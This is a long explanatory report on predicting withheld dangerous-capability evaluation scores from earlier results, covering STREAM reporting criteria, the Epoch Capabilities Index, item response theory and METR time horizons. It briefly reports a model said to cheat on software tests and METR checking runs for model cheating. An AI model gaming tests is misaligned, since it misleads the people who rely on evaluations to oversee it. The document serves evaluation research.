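# Predicting Withheld Dangerous-Capability Evaluation Results from Earlier Results

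## Which results are withheld, and what is left to predict from

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping with a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems, or working alone for long periods. AI developers run these tests on new models around the time of release and publish some of the results in documents called model cards or system cards. Government institutes and independent evaluators also run such tests. For many new models, though, the result on a given test is not public. People outside the company then estimate it from the scores the developer did publish and from earlier models' results. In doing so, they assume that a relation found among earlier models still holds for a new one, which its developer may have built or tested differently.

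The tests measure a model's abilities, regardless of its aims. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a model that helps a criminal can be dangerous while behaving just as its user intends.

In biology, a common example is the Virology Capabilities Test, written by the biosecurity group SecureBio. The model must troubleshoot virology laboratory protocols, often from text and an image together. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions from their own sub-fields. For cyber, OpenAI uses a Cyber Range of 15 simulated networks, which the model attacks from start to finish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the scoring as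 pass or fail over 16 trials.

The best-known autonomy measure is the time horizon from METR, an evaluation group in Berkeley. It is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by the time a skilled human would need. Even a published result can be imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval that *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives as 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves, and hard ones are scarce. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer.

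McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that governments and third parties need evaluation results to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough. Early results also leave more time to prepare safeguards and defences. The need is greatest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer can't reverse a release. Outsiders also have a reason to distrust developers' own reports, since Ho and Berg note that developers have an incentive to test lightly or underreport because an alarming result brings extra safety work.

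### Five ways for a score to be missing

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Neither side has to publish the test results or say whether a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An outsider who estimates one of these results may therefore never learn how far off the estimate was.

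Other results are published late. Fortune (2025) found that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, told a reporter on April 2 that one was "forthcoming", and still had not published one a week later. OpenAI's card for its Deep Research system also appeared weeks after the product. These delays are inconvenient for policy but useful for studying prediction, because the true score is eventually published, as with METR's delayed time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview.

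A developer may also publish a verdict instead of a number. Google DeepMind, for example, placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A statistician would call this a censored score, because the reader learns only which side of a threshold it fell on. A numerical threshold would give an upper bound on the score, but the Future of Life Institute's summary describes a holistic, expert-led judgement, which leaves little to convert into a bound. An earlier edition of the same grading sheet, the institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), lists one developer that reported expert-designed tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) but no quantitative results.

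A forecaster may also have results for a different version of the model. Mahajan and a co-author (2026) pointed out in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* that when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026, it published a system card only for Thinking. They first wrote as if Pro were a separate model, but after readers objected, they conceded that it is probably the same model with extra machinery that produces several lines of reasoning and picks the best. They had once run LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, on GPT-5.2 Pro by mistake, and saw what they call quite a high uplift over the Thinking version. That was only one accidental run, but it is a reason not to assume that Pro would score the same as Thinking.

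Finally, the score may not exist. For GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI stated that it had not rerun its safety evaluations on the Pro setting, because it considered the ordinary version's results strong proxies. It made an exception for biology, where the model was already near the company's "High" threshold. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of biological testing for DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3, so a reader can't tell whether the companies ran tests without reporting them or ran none.

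### Reasons for withholding, and what STREAM requires

The most defensible reason for withholding results is that details of a weapons test can help someone build the weapon, but that doesn't explain everything developers leave out. Ho and Berg reviewed eight AI companies in June 2025 and found that four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released no information on whether they had done biological evaluations. By the time of the 2026 index, xAI had published some. Even the fuller reports omitted harmless facts. For example, Anthropic tested how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan a bioweapons acquisition, and set a threshold of five times the 25% baseline score of people who had only the internet. Taken literally, that is a score of 125%, but the system card didn't give the range of possible scores.

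Developers also withhold results for commercial reasons. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to redact, removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, on the grounds that confidential data could speed up rival developers. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. This evidence concerned the pace of research rather than any single test score, but the same motive would apply equally to a score that revealed how strong an unreleased model was.

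Tests also take time and money. Mahajan's accidental run of LAB-Bench, a set of written questions, cost about $6,000. Trials in which people do real laboratory work cost far more, and Ho and Berg suggest that developers might run them about every six months instead of for every release.

McCaslin and colleagues drew up the STREAM reporting standard, with advice from 23 experts, to get useful disclosure despite all this. Version 1 covers chemical and biological benchmarks and has 28 criteria, each scored 1, 0.5 or 0. Under the criteria that matter most for prediction, the developer should name the exact model version it tested and, if that wasn't the released one, estimate the difference in capability. It should also list the active safeguards and describe its elicitation, meaning how it used prompts, tools, computing budget and the removal of refusals to get the model's best performance.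 It should give mean or maximum scores with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs, and state what score would rule a dangerous ability in or out. The developer may leave out a hazardous detail if it shows the detail to an independent party and prints that party's attestation. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a report that describes a dangerous model can still meet the whole standard.

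Reporting practice in 2025 fell well short of the STREAM criteria. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen for being among the most detailed. For 16 of STREAM's 23 criteria, at least one of the three reports gave some or all of the required information, but the account of any single test generally met far fewer. None of the reports gave an example question or a full account of elicitation. The best-documented Gemini test at least partly met only 5 of 19 applicable criteria.

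### The evidence that remains

The target model is the model whose score is missing, and the reference cohort is the set of earlier models whose scores are known. An outsider usually has the cohort's results on the withheld test and some of the target's published results on other tests, called seed scores. Sometimes the outsider also knows how the target ranks against another model. For instance, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 trailed Claude Mythos Preview on two biological sequence tasks, so anyone who has the Mythos scores has an upper bound for the Opus scores. The target's release date is nearly always known too, and it helps because newer models tend to score higher.

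These sources provide less evidence than they seem to. Companies seldom run each other's private tests, so the cohort for such a test may be a handful of models from one developer. Ho and Berg note, for example, that nobody outside knew how OpenAI's o4-mini would do on Anthropic's bioweapons trial. Public benchmarks do allow comparison across companies, but two of the three most common biology benchmarks were largely saturated by mid-2025, with models scoring too near the top for the tests to separate them. The seed scores also have problems. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-and-benchmark pairs. When several organisations had measured the same thing, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

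### Fit, place, read off

Most of the methods work in three steps. They use the reference cohort to fit a relation between seed scores and scores on the withheld test, put the target model's seed scores into that relation, and read off the missing score with an interval around it.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Five earlier models have general scores of 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140, and they scored 12, 18, 31, 36 and 48% on a cyber test. The best-fitting straight line is

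y = −79 + 0.9x

where x is the general score and y the cyber score. The target model has a general score of 150, so the line gives 56%. The usual 95% prediction interval is

ŷ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here ŷ is the predicted score, s the typical scatter of the cohort around the line (2.2 points), n the number of models, x₀ the target's general score, x̄ the cohort's average, and t a multiplier that is large when n is small (3.18 for five models). The result is 56 ± 10, or 46 to 66%. For a target in the middle of the cohort it would be ± 7.5. The last term under the root makes the difference: it grows as the target moves away from the cohort's average, and a new leading model is usually beyond the cohort's edge. (A straight line also can't be right for ever. At a general score of 200 this one predicts 101%, which is why forecasters often fit an S-shaped curve to percentages.)

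The interval covers the kind of scatter seen among the five models, but not cohort shift, which is a difference between the target and the cohort that changes how one score relates to the other. For example, the Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic experimented with ways to reduce Claude Opus 4.7's cyber abilities in particular while training it. If that worked, a line through earlier Claude models would predict too high a cyber score, and adding more earlier models would not help. Refusals can likewise make a predicted virology score too high.

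The shift can also come from a change in the test. OpenAI's o3 report gave a Virology Capabilities Test score of 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1, in a format where each question has a single right answer. Reed and colleagues report that SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, where the model must find every right answer, and got 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. The question sets also differed slightly. A line fitted to scores from one format and checked against the other would be off by about 15 points for o3, even if it predicted the model's ability correctly.

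The other problem is scores that are missing not at random, meaning that their absence is related to what they would have been. If developers publish low virology scores and withhold high ones, the cohort will have too few high scorers, and a line fitted to it will underestimate the scores of the models whose results are missing. A score missing because a test server broke would not introduce this bias. It is unclear how often developers withhold dangerous-capability results selectively. McCaslin and colleagues cite selective reporting of general benchmarks and treat similar behaviour in safety tests as a future possibility.

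### Checking a prediction against a naive guess

A forecaster tests a method with a back-test, which means hiding a known result, predicting it from the rest, and comparing the two. The usual summary is the median absolute error, the middle value when the misses are ranked by size, regardless of direction. In the invented example, hiding each of the five models in turn and refitting the line gives a median absolute error of 2.5 points.

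A median error of 2.5 points is good only if simple guesses do worse. Here they do. Guessing the mean of the other four models gives a median error of about 14 points, and guessing that each model repeats its predecessor's score gives 9, so the line improves on both. On a saturated test where every model scores between 93 and 97%, guessing the cohort's mean would already come within two or three points, and a method with a median error of 2.5 might add nothing.

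The median also doesn't show how large the misses above it are. If a method does well on nine ordinary models and badly on a tenth whose ability jumped suddenly, the median will hardly change. For a dangerous capability, that tenth model is the one people most want to know about. The choice of which models to hide also matters. If the forecaster hides one at random, its successors stay in the cohort and guide the fit. A real target has no successors yet, so a fair back-test hides every later model too.

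## The Epoch Capabilities Index: putting models and tests on one scale

The straight line in the invented example required a general score for every model. Such a score is hard to produce because the models in a cohort have rarely taken the same tests. A 2023 model may have results only on tests that every new model now passes, while a 2026 model may have results only on tests that didn't exist in 2023. If a forecaster averaged whatever scores each model had, the average would depend as much on the choice of tests as on the model. Epoch AI addresses this problem with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single number computed from an incomplete table of results. Its statistical methods come from school testing.

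### Two classes and two exam papers

Suppose one class takes exam X and averages 70%, and another takes exam Y and averages 60%. We can't tell from the averages whether the first class is stronger or exam X is easier. Examiners can find out by putting the same ten questions, called anchor questions, in both exams. If the first class gets 50% on those ten and the second gets 65%, then the second class is stronger and Y must be the harder exam. This method, called test equating, lets examiners convert marks on one exam into marks on the other.

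It works only if the anchor questions measure the same thing in both classes. If the second class had already done those ten questions as homework, its 65% would reflect the homework. The examiners would mistakenly conclude that the class was strong and paper Y was hard, so every mark they converted would be wrong.

Item response theory (IRT) does the same thing using a formula for how likely a test-taker of a given ability is to correctly answer a question of a given difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains that a statistician can use IRT to estimate abilities and difficulties together from a table of test-takers' results on each question. The older method is to count the correct answers. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) recommends IRT for AI because it can directly compare systems that answered different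 questions.

The drawback is that "ability" means whatever the formula defines it to mean. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations measure, points out that two models with the same share of right answers can get different ability scores under IRT. This happens when they miss different questions, some of which separate strong from weak test-takers more sharply than others.

### One curve per benchmark

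Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, because many benchmarks publish only a total score. Their formula for the score that a model should get is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where p is the expected score, C the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. Ho and colleagues compare this with chess, where players and puzzles both have ratings. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As its capability rises further, the score climbs along an S-shaped curve towards 100%.

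The slope sets how steep the S is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. As a model's ECI increases from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

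Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them all together to minimize the squared gaps between expected and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values. Benchmark difficulty is therefore estimated from the scores, not set by hand. A benchmark gets a high difficulty if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it, and a model gets a high capability if it does well on hard benchmarks.

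The overlaps in the table determine the answer, even though the method sounds circular. Any benchmark that two models have both taken works like the examiners' shared questions, so the index excludes models with three or fewer benchmarks. Every benchmark in the table must therefore meet the condition on anchor questions, which is that it measures the same thing in all the models that took it.

Even with plenty of overlap, the scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, so every expected score stays the same. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties and halving all the slopes also leaves the expected scores unchanged. Someone therefore has to set the scale by fixing two values. The paper gives WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch sets Claude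 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch also calls these two models anchors, but they only set the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water do on a thermometer. Giving them different values would change the numbers on the scale but not any predicted score. Because their values are fixed, the two models have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

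The overlaps matter much more, as Anthropic's private version of the index shows. According to *Epoch AI*, a third-party summary of an Anthropic system card, Anthropic took Epoch's code and added its own private benchmarks. The resulting index uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few scores connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so an outsider can't compare an ECI value from Anthropic's system card with Epoch's values or use it in Epoch's curves.

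### Reading off a missing score

To predict a withheld score, the forecaster turns the formula round to get the target model's capability from a seed score, then puts that capability into the curve of the withheld test. An invented example has two tests. Test A has difficulty 0 and slope 1, and the target scored 73% on it, so

C = 0 + ln(0.73 / 0.27) / 1 ≈ 1.0

Test B is the withheld one. Earlier models' results put its difficulty at 2 and its slope at 1.5, so

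p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5 × (1.0 − 2))) ≈ 0.18

and the prediction is 18%.

Now suppose that the developer trained the model specifically on problems like those in A, which raised its score on A alone to 85%. Its estimated capability rises to 1.7 and the prediction for B rises to 40%, though its performance on B has not changed. This is the homework problem again. If the special training was for B instead, the forecaster still predicts 18% but the true score is higher, and underestimating is the worse mistake for a dangerous capability.

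More seed scores help if the special training affected only some of the tests. If the model also scored 73% on three other tests just like A, which the training did not affect, the best-fitting capability is 1.15 and the prediction for B is 22% instead of 40%. But a developer that trains for public benchmarks in general may raise all four scores to 85%, and then the prediction is 40% again.

Seed scores near the top of a test are a poor basis for prediction, even when they are not inflated. For example, on a harder withheld test with difficulty 4 and slope 1.5, the predicted score is 31% if the target scored 97% on A, and 71% if it scored 99%. A few mislabelled questions could account for that two-point difference on A. Epoch now includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

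A predicted score also needs an interval. In November 2026 Epoch AI announced that it was moving to a Bayesian version of the index, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best estimate. If the target's capability in the example could be from 0.7 to 1.3, the expected score on B ranges from 12 to 26%. Individual results also scatter around the curve. Epoch estimates this noise separately for each benchmark, initially assuming that 10 points is typical at the middle of the curve. At an expected score of 18%, the typical noise falls to about 8 points. Neither kind of uncertainty includes cohort shift, so a model whose seed scores reflect special training could get a narrow interval around the wrong number.

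The public index uses only benchmark scores, not a model's release date or developer. This makes it simple to interpret, but the developer turns out to matter.

### How close the predictions come

Ho and colleagues checked the method by ten-fold cross-validation, hiding a tenth of the scores at a time and predicting them from the rest. The mean squared error was 0.0098, so a typical miss was about 10 percentage points. The R² was 0.86, meaning that the squared errors were 14% as large as those from guessing the overall average every time. These figures imply that guessing the average would typically miss by about 27 points.

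The overall average is an easy guess to beat because the table mixes old benchmarks that nearly every model passes with new ones that nearly every model fails. The paper doesn't compare its results with better naive guesses, such as the benchmark's own average or the previous model's score. The hidden scores also came from throughout the table, and the cohort usually still included later models, so 10 points is probably too optimistic for a new leading model.

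The cross-validation also can't show whether the S-curve has the right shape. Straight lines that stop at 0 and 100% gave an R² of 0.87. The two shapes agree in the middle, where most of the evidence is, but disagree near the ends. For example, for a model of capability 0.5, the S-curve gives about 10% on test B, while a straight line with the same midpoint and steepness gives 0%. The choice of shape can therefore determine whether we predict that a model has begun to succeed at something dangerous.

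One of the paper's checks forecasts later results from earlier ones, but it forecasts capability rather than single scores. The authors extended the trend among leading models as of September 2024, the hardest date for the method, and compared it with the following year. The forecast was slightly low. Every model that raised the top capability after that date was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and none of the leading models behind the trend were. Such a jump matters most for a target with no seed scores, because the forecaster has to guess its capability from its release date. If the target has seed scores, they reflect the jump.

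A single capability number can help predict benchmark results because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Part of this correlation comes from including models released years apart, which Epoch AI warns differ on almost any task. A high correlation across three years of models may therefore be little help in predicting how two models from the same month compare, which is often what a forecaster wants to know.

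On some benchmarks, the prediction errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the predictions were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, an image-based geography test, the Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. They suggest that where such differences matter, extending the trend on the benchmark itself may work better than predicting from the general capability number.

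They also looked for signs that developers inflate scores by training for particular tests. Using benchmarks from 2024 onwards, they fitted the model separately to nine that at least one leading developer had reported and ten that none had. Estimated capabilities averaged 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, on a scale where leading models gained 0.55 units a year. Random splits of the benchmarks often gave gaps nearly as large, so the difference wasn't statistically significant.

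This is only mildly reassuring. A difference of 0.12 units is roughly 3 points on the ECI scale, which would raise an expected score from 50% to 65% on a test as steep as ARC-AGI. An average over all models could also hide one developer that trains heavily for tests. Epoch AI says in its FAQ on the index that there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more than others.

Another worry is that a developer can report only the tests on which its model looks best. Epoch tries to limit this by running some benchmarks itself and by collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whatever the outcome. This protects the seed scores but not the results of private dangerous-capability tests, for which the developer's own reports may be the only source.

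### "Claudiness"

The misses on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench are part of a wider pattern. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the index. This technique finds weighted sums of benchmark scores, called components, that account for as much of the variance in the scores as possible. The largest component accounted for about half of the variance. It gave all the benchmarks positive and fairly similar weights, so it looks like general capability.

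Half is much lower than the cross-validation R² of 0.86, probably partly because the two figures are defined differently. Predicting that models score higher on easy benchmarks than on hard ones raises the R², whereas a component analysis normally removes each benchmark's average first. The component analysis gives the stricter figure, which is more useful for predicting a withheld score because the forecaster usually already knows whether the test is hard.

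One other component stood out, with large positive weights on tests where the model acts as an agent, such as using a computer or doing office tasks, and negative weights on video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

The evidence for this component is weak. Burnham calls it borderline significant because it was only about as large as the second component found in random data of the same shape. He also had to fill gaps in the table before the analysis, using the scores of the five most similar models, which may have made the data look more regular than they are. Still, the component fits what Anthropic was known to be working on, and the misses that Ho and colleagues found are consistent with it.

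If the pattern is real, a forecaster can correct for it. Suppose Claude models usually score 8 points above their predicted value on an agentic cyber test. A forecaster with several Claude models in the cohort can add 8 points to the prediction for the next Claude model. A forecaster with only OpenAI models in the cohort would not know that the correction was needed.

Burnham uses the result to ask why general capability explains so much. One possibility, which he calls the "deep" world, is that there is a single underlying ability, so a developer who improves it improves the model at everything. The other, the "contingent" world, is that the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on each. The two worlds would produce much the same benchmark table, though he takes the Claude component as a bit of evidence for the contingent one.

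If there is a single underlying ability, a model that gets better at mathematics and programming also gets better at troubleshooting virology experiments, whether or not the developer wants that. If the abilities are separate, there is no reason to expect this, because few customers pay for help with dangerous pathogens and developers try to hold such help back. A relation fitted on ordinary benchmarks could then fail on the dangerous-capability tests that developers withhold.

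Summarising a model's results on tests of behaviour seems to require several numbers. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted IRT models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. None of these is a capability, but strict refusal can lower a capability score, and a single capability number does not account for this.

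The same paper describes an alternative to prediction for anyone who can query the model. On several of the benchmarks, about ten questions, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, were enough to estimate the full score, which cut the cost by 97 to 99%. If the model is public and only the test result is missing, a short test may be better than a long chain of inference. Outsiders can't run such a test when the questions are secret, as they often are for weapons tests.

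### Few models, bunched together

Examiners usually calibrate a school test on many pupils whose abilities are well spread out. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI data often looks quite different from the data statisticians developed the standard IRT tools for, with fewer test-takers, far more questions, and abilities that may be skewed or clustered. The paper examines how far these differences undermine the estimates.

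Bunching can leave the prediction for a stronger model very uncertain. Suppose that on a hard cyber test, the best earlier model, with a capability of 1, scored 5%, and a weaker one, with a capability of 0, scored about 1%. A curve with difficulty 2.96 and slope 1.5 fits these results, giving 5.0% and 1.2%. So does a curve with difficulty 1.98 and slope 3, which gives 5.0% and 0.3%. On a test of 40 tasks, where one task is worth 2.5 percentage points, nobody could tell the two curves apart. But for a target model with a capability of 2, the first curve predicts 19% and the second 51%.

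Adding more weak models to the cohort would hardly help, because they would all be on the flat part of both curves. The forecaster needs a model that scores in the middle, and there may not be one yet for a new dangerous-capability test. Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges and the only cyber test among the paper's 38 benchmarks, had this problem because most of its scores were clustered near the bottom.

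Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks of this kind. If so, its predictions for the next strong model will be too low. Epoch's Bayesian version makes such estimates more stable by assuming that a benchmark's slope is similar to those of the others. This is sensible, but it makes the prediction depend on how steep tests in mathematics and general knowledge usually are. A cyber test that requires a model to complete a long chain of steps could well be steeper.

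### The mathematics, software and cyber indices

Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the mathematics and software indices keep the difficulties and slopes from the general index and refit only the models' capabilities, using benchmarks from the one domain. A model needs scores on at least two of these benchmarks to get a value. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160.

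All of these indices put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so they can't show whether one ability is growing faster than another over the long run. If cyber ability had risen twice as fast as general capability between those two models, the cyber index and the general index would both show a gain of 20 points. The indices can still show that one model, or one developer's family of models, has suddenly moved ahead in a domain.

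Epoch uses a different procedure for cyber because the general index contains almost no cyber benchmarks. It first refits the whole statistical model with 34 cyber benchmarks added, using its older, non-Bayesian method, and then computes each AI model's cyber capability from that fit. Some AI models, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a cyber value but no general one.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) presented the first version of the cyber index in June 2026, with about fifteen benchmarks. Most measured how well a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners in April was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

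The early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in capability. Some people had therefore argued that Mythos was nothing special, which was true of the version whose scores they had seen. Several of the tests in that debate were also close to saturated, which hid the gap between GPT-5.5 and the April version. A forecaster who used the early scores to predict the April model's results would have started with too low an estimate of its capability.

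To build the index, Epoch had to make many decisions about whether scores were comparable. OpenAI had changed the set-up of its hacking challenges between o3 and GPT-5, so Epoch kept the results from the two set-ups separate. ExploitGym, a set of 898 real software vulnerabilities, estimates that only 60 to 70% of its cases can be solved as intended, so Epoch treated 65% as a perfect score. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. Epoch had to leave this result out because the institute didn't publish the average progress per attempt, which the index needs.

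Epoch's documentation reports no test of whether the cyber index predicts a withheld cyber score better than the general index does, so this is not yet known. The higher correlations between benchmarks of the same category are only weak evidence that it does, because the gap between 0.79 and 0.68 is small and those figures aren't specific to cyber.

The Mythos result doesn't settle this either. Mythos was 7 months ahead of the cyber trend, so a forecast based only on its release date would have been too low. A forecast based on the general index might not have been, because the model's general capability may have jumped by just as much. The cyber index already includes Mythos's cyber scores, so its agreement with them is no evidence that it could have predicted them.

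Someone would have to back-test both indices on the same hidden cyber scores to see which predicts them better. Even if the cyber index predicted them better, a forecaster could use it only for models with some published cyber results. For a developer that releases no cyber scores, the general index would be the only one of the two available.

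## METR time horizons estimated before METR published them

Several forecasters have used the ECI and similar indices to estimate METR's time horizons before METR published them. These forecasts are useful to study because METR often publishes its own estimate within weeks or months, so anyone can check them.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts as each task's length. Where it has no usable timings, a researcher estimates the length. The AI model attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

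METR (2026), in a March post on its modelling assumptions, gives the curve that it fits to each model's results. It is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, h the 50% horizon and β the slope. This is the same S-curve as in the ECI, except that METR takes a task's difficulty from human working time instead of estimating it from the models' scores. The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers:

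80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's 50% horizon is 12 hours and its 80% horizon is 70 minutes, which implies a logistic curve with a slope of about 0.6. That curve predicts success on 81% of one-hour tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks. Because success declines slowly as tasks get longer, a small change in success rates can move the 50% horizon a long way.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that estimating a model's time horizon takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs themselves should take about a day. Staff first work out how to get good performance from the model on a small set of practice tasks. They then launch about a thousand runs, restart the ones that break, and check by hand for cheating by the model. METR also has limited staff and skips some models. It added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart 15 days after release, GPT-5.2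 after 55 days, and Gemini 3 Pro after 77 days.

METR's policy is to publish a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. Such an estimate is harder to get for the strongest models, because the suite has so few tasks that they fail. Long horizons are therefore probably missing more often than short ones.

### From an index to a horizon

The usual method is to take the models that have both a capability index and a METR horizon, and fit the line

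ln(h) = a + b × index

The forecaster then inserts the new model's index and converts the logarithm back into hours. A fixed increase in the index multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points double the 80% horizon. By that rule, an index five points too high makes the forecast twice as long as it should be.

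Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, traces the method to Ho and colleagues' paper on the ECI. Ho and colleagues fitted the line on 60% of the models and tested it on the other 40%, where it had an R² of 0.85. Single benchmarks did worse, with a median R² of 0.62, and some, including SWE-bench Verified, made the predictions worse. The line has a slope of 3.69 on the paper's capability scale, so the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units. The leading models gain 0.55 units a year, so their horizons double about every four months.

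### Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex

Donahue also points to a February 2026 forum post that estimated the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released on February 5. The forecaster added four newer benchmarks to the ECI's statistical model because the developers had published few scores on the older ones. The regression used eight models released after OpenAI's o3. The forecaster gave the strongest about twice the weight of the weakest, reasoning that a new model probably resembles recent ones more.

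The forecaster had three seed scores for Codex and four for Opus, and the only benchmark they shared was Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work. Codex scored 65% on it and Opus scored 63%. But Anthropic had also published a very high score for Opus on ARC-AGI-2, which the statistical model estimated to be the hardest of all the benchmarks, and this pushed the estimate for Opus far above the one for Codex.

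The forecaster didn't trust this result because Anthropic seemed to have chosen favourable tests to publish. It had reported a score on ARC-AGI-2 but not on SWE-Bench Pro, a hard test of software repair. OpenAI could have done the same. The forecaster therefore used judgement to lower both estimates, to about 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

Selective publication can substantially bias these forecasts. If a single benchmark typically places a model 5 ECI points too high or too low, and a developer runs ten benchmarks and publishes the best four results, those four will on average place the model about 4.5 points too high. At five points per doubling, the forecast 80% horizon would be almost twice as long as it should be, even though every published score is accurate.

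If developers had always picked scores in this way, the fitted line would already allow for most of the bias. But in February, many of the older models' scores came from independent evaluators, while the new models' scores came from the developers. Donahue later avoided most of this problem by using self-reported scores for 18 of his 19 models. He found a gap of 6 to 11 points between an index computed from self-reported scores and one computed from third-party scores. About 11 points double the horizon on his scale, so mixing the two kinds of scores could change a forecast by a factor of 1.4 to 2.

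Inflated individual scores seem to account for very little of that gap. In Donahue's earlier research, developers over-reported by an average of 1.13 percentage points across 180 comparisons. The choice of which tests to report may matter more, and readers can't correct for it without knowing which results the developer left out.

Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark scores, and the forecaster refitted everything on February 20. The new scores changed the benchmarks' estimated difficulty, lowering it for ARC-AGI-2 and raising it for SWE-Bench Pro. When a benchmark's estimated difficulty falls by 5 points and its slope stays the same, the capability implied by any given score also falls by 5 points. Opus's estimate therefore fell and Codex's rose slightly above it, even though neither model had new results. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead at 11 hours.

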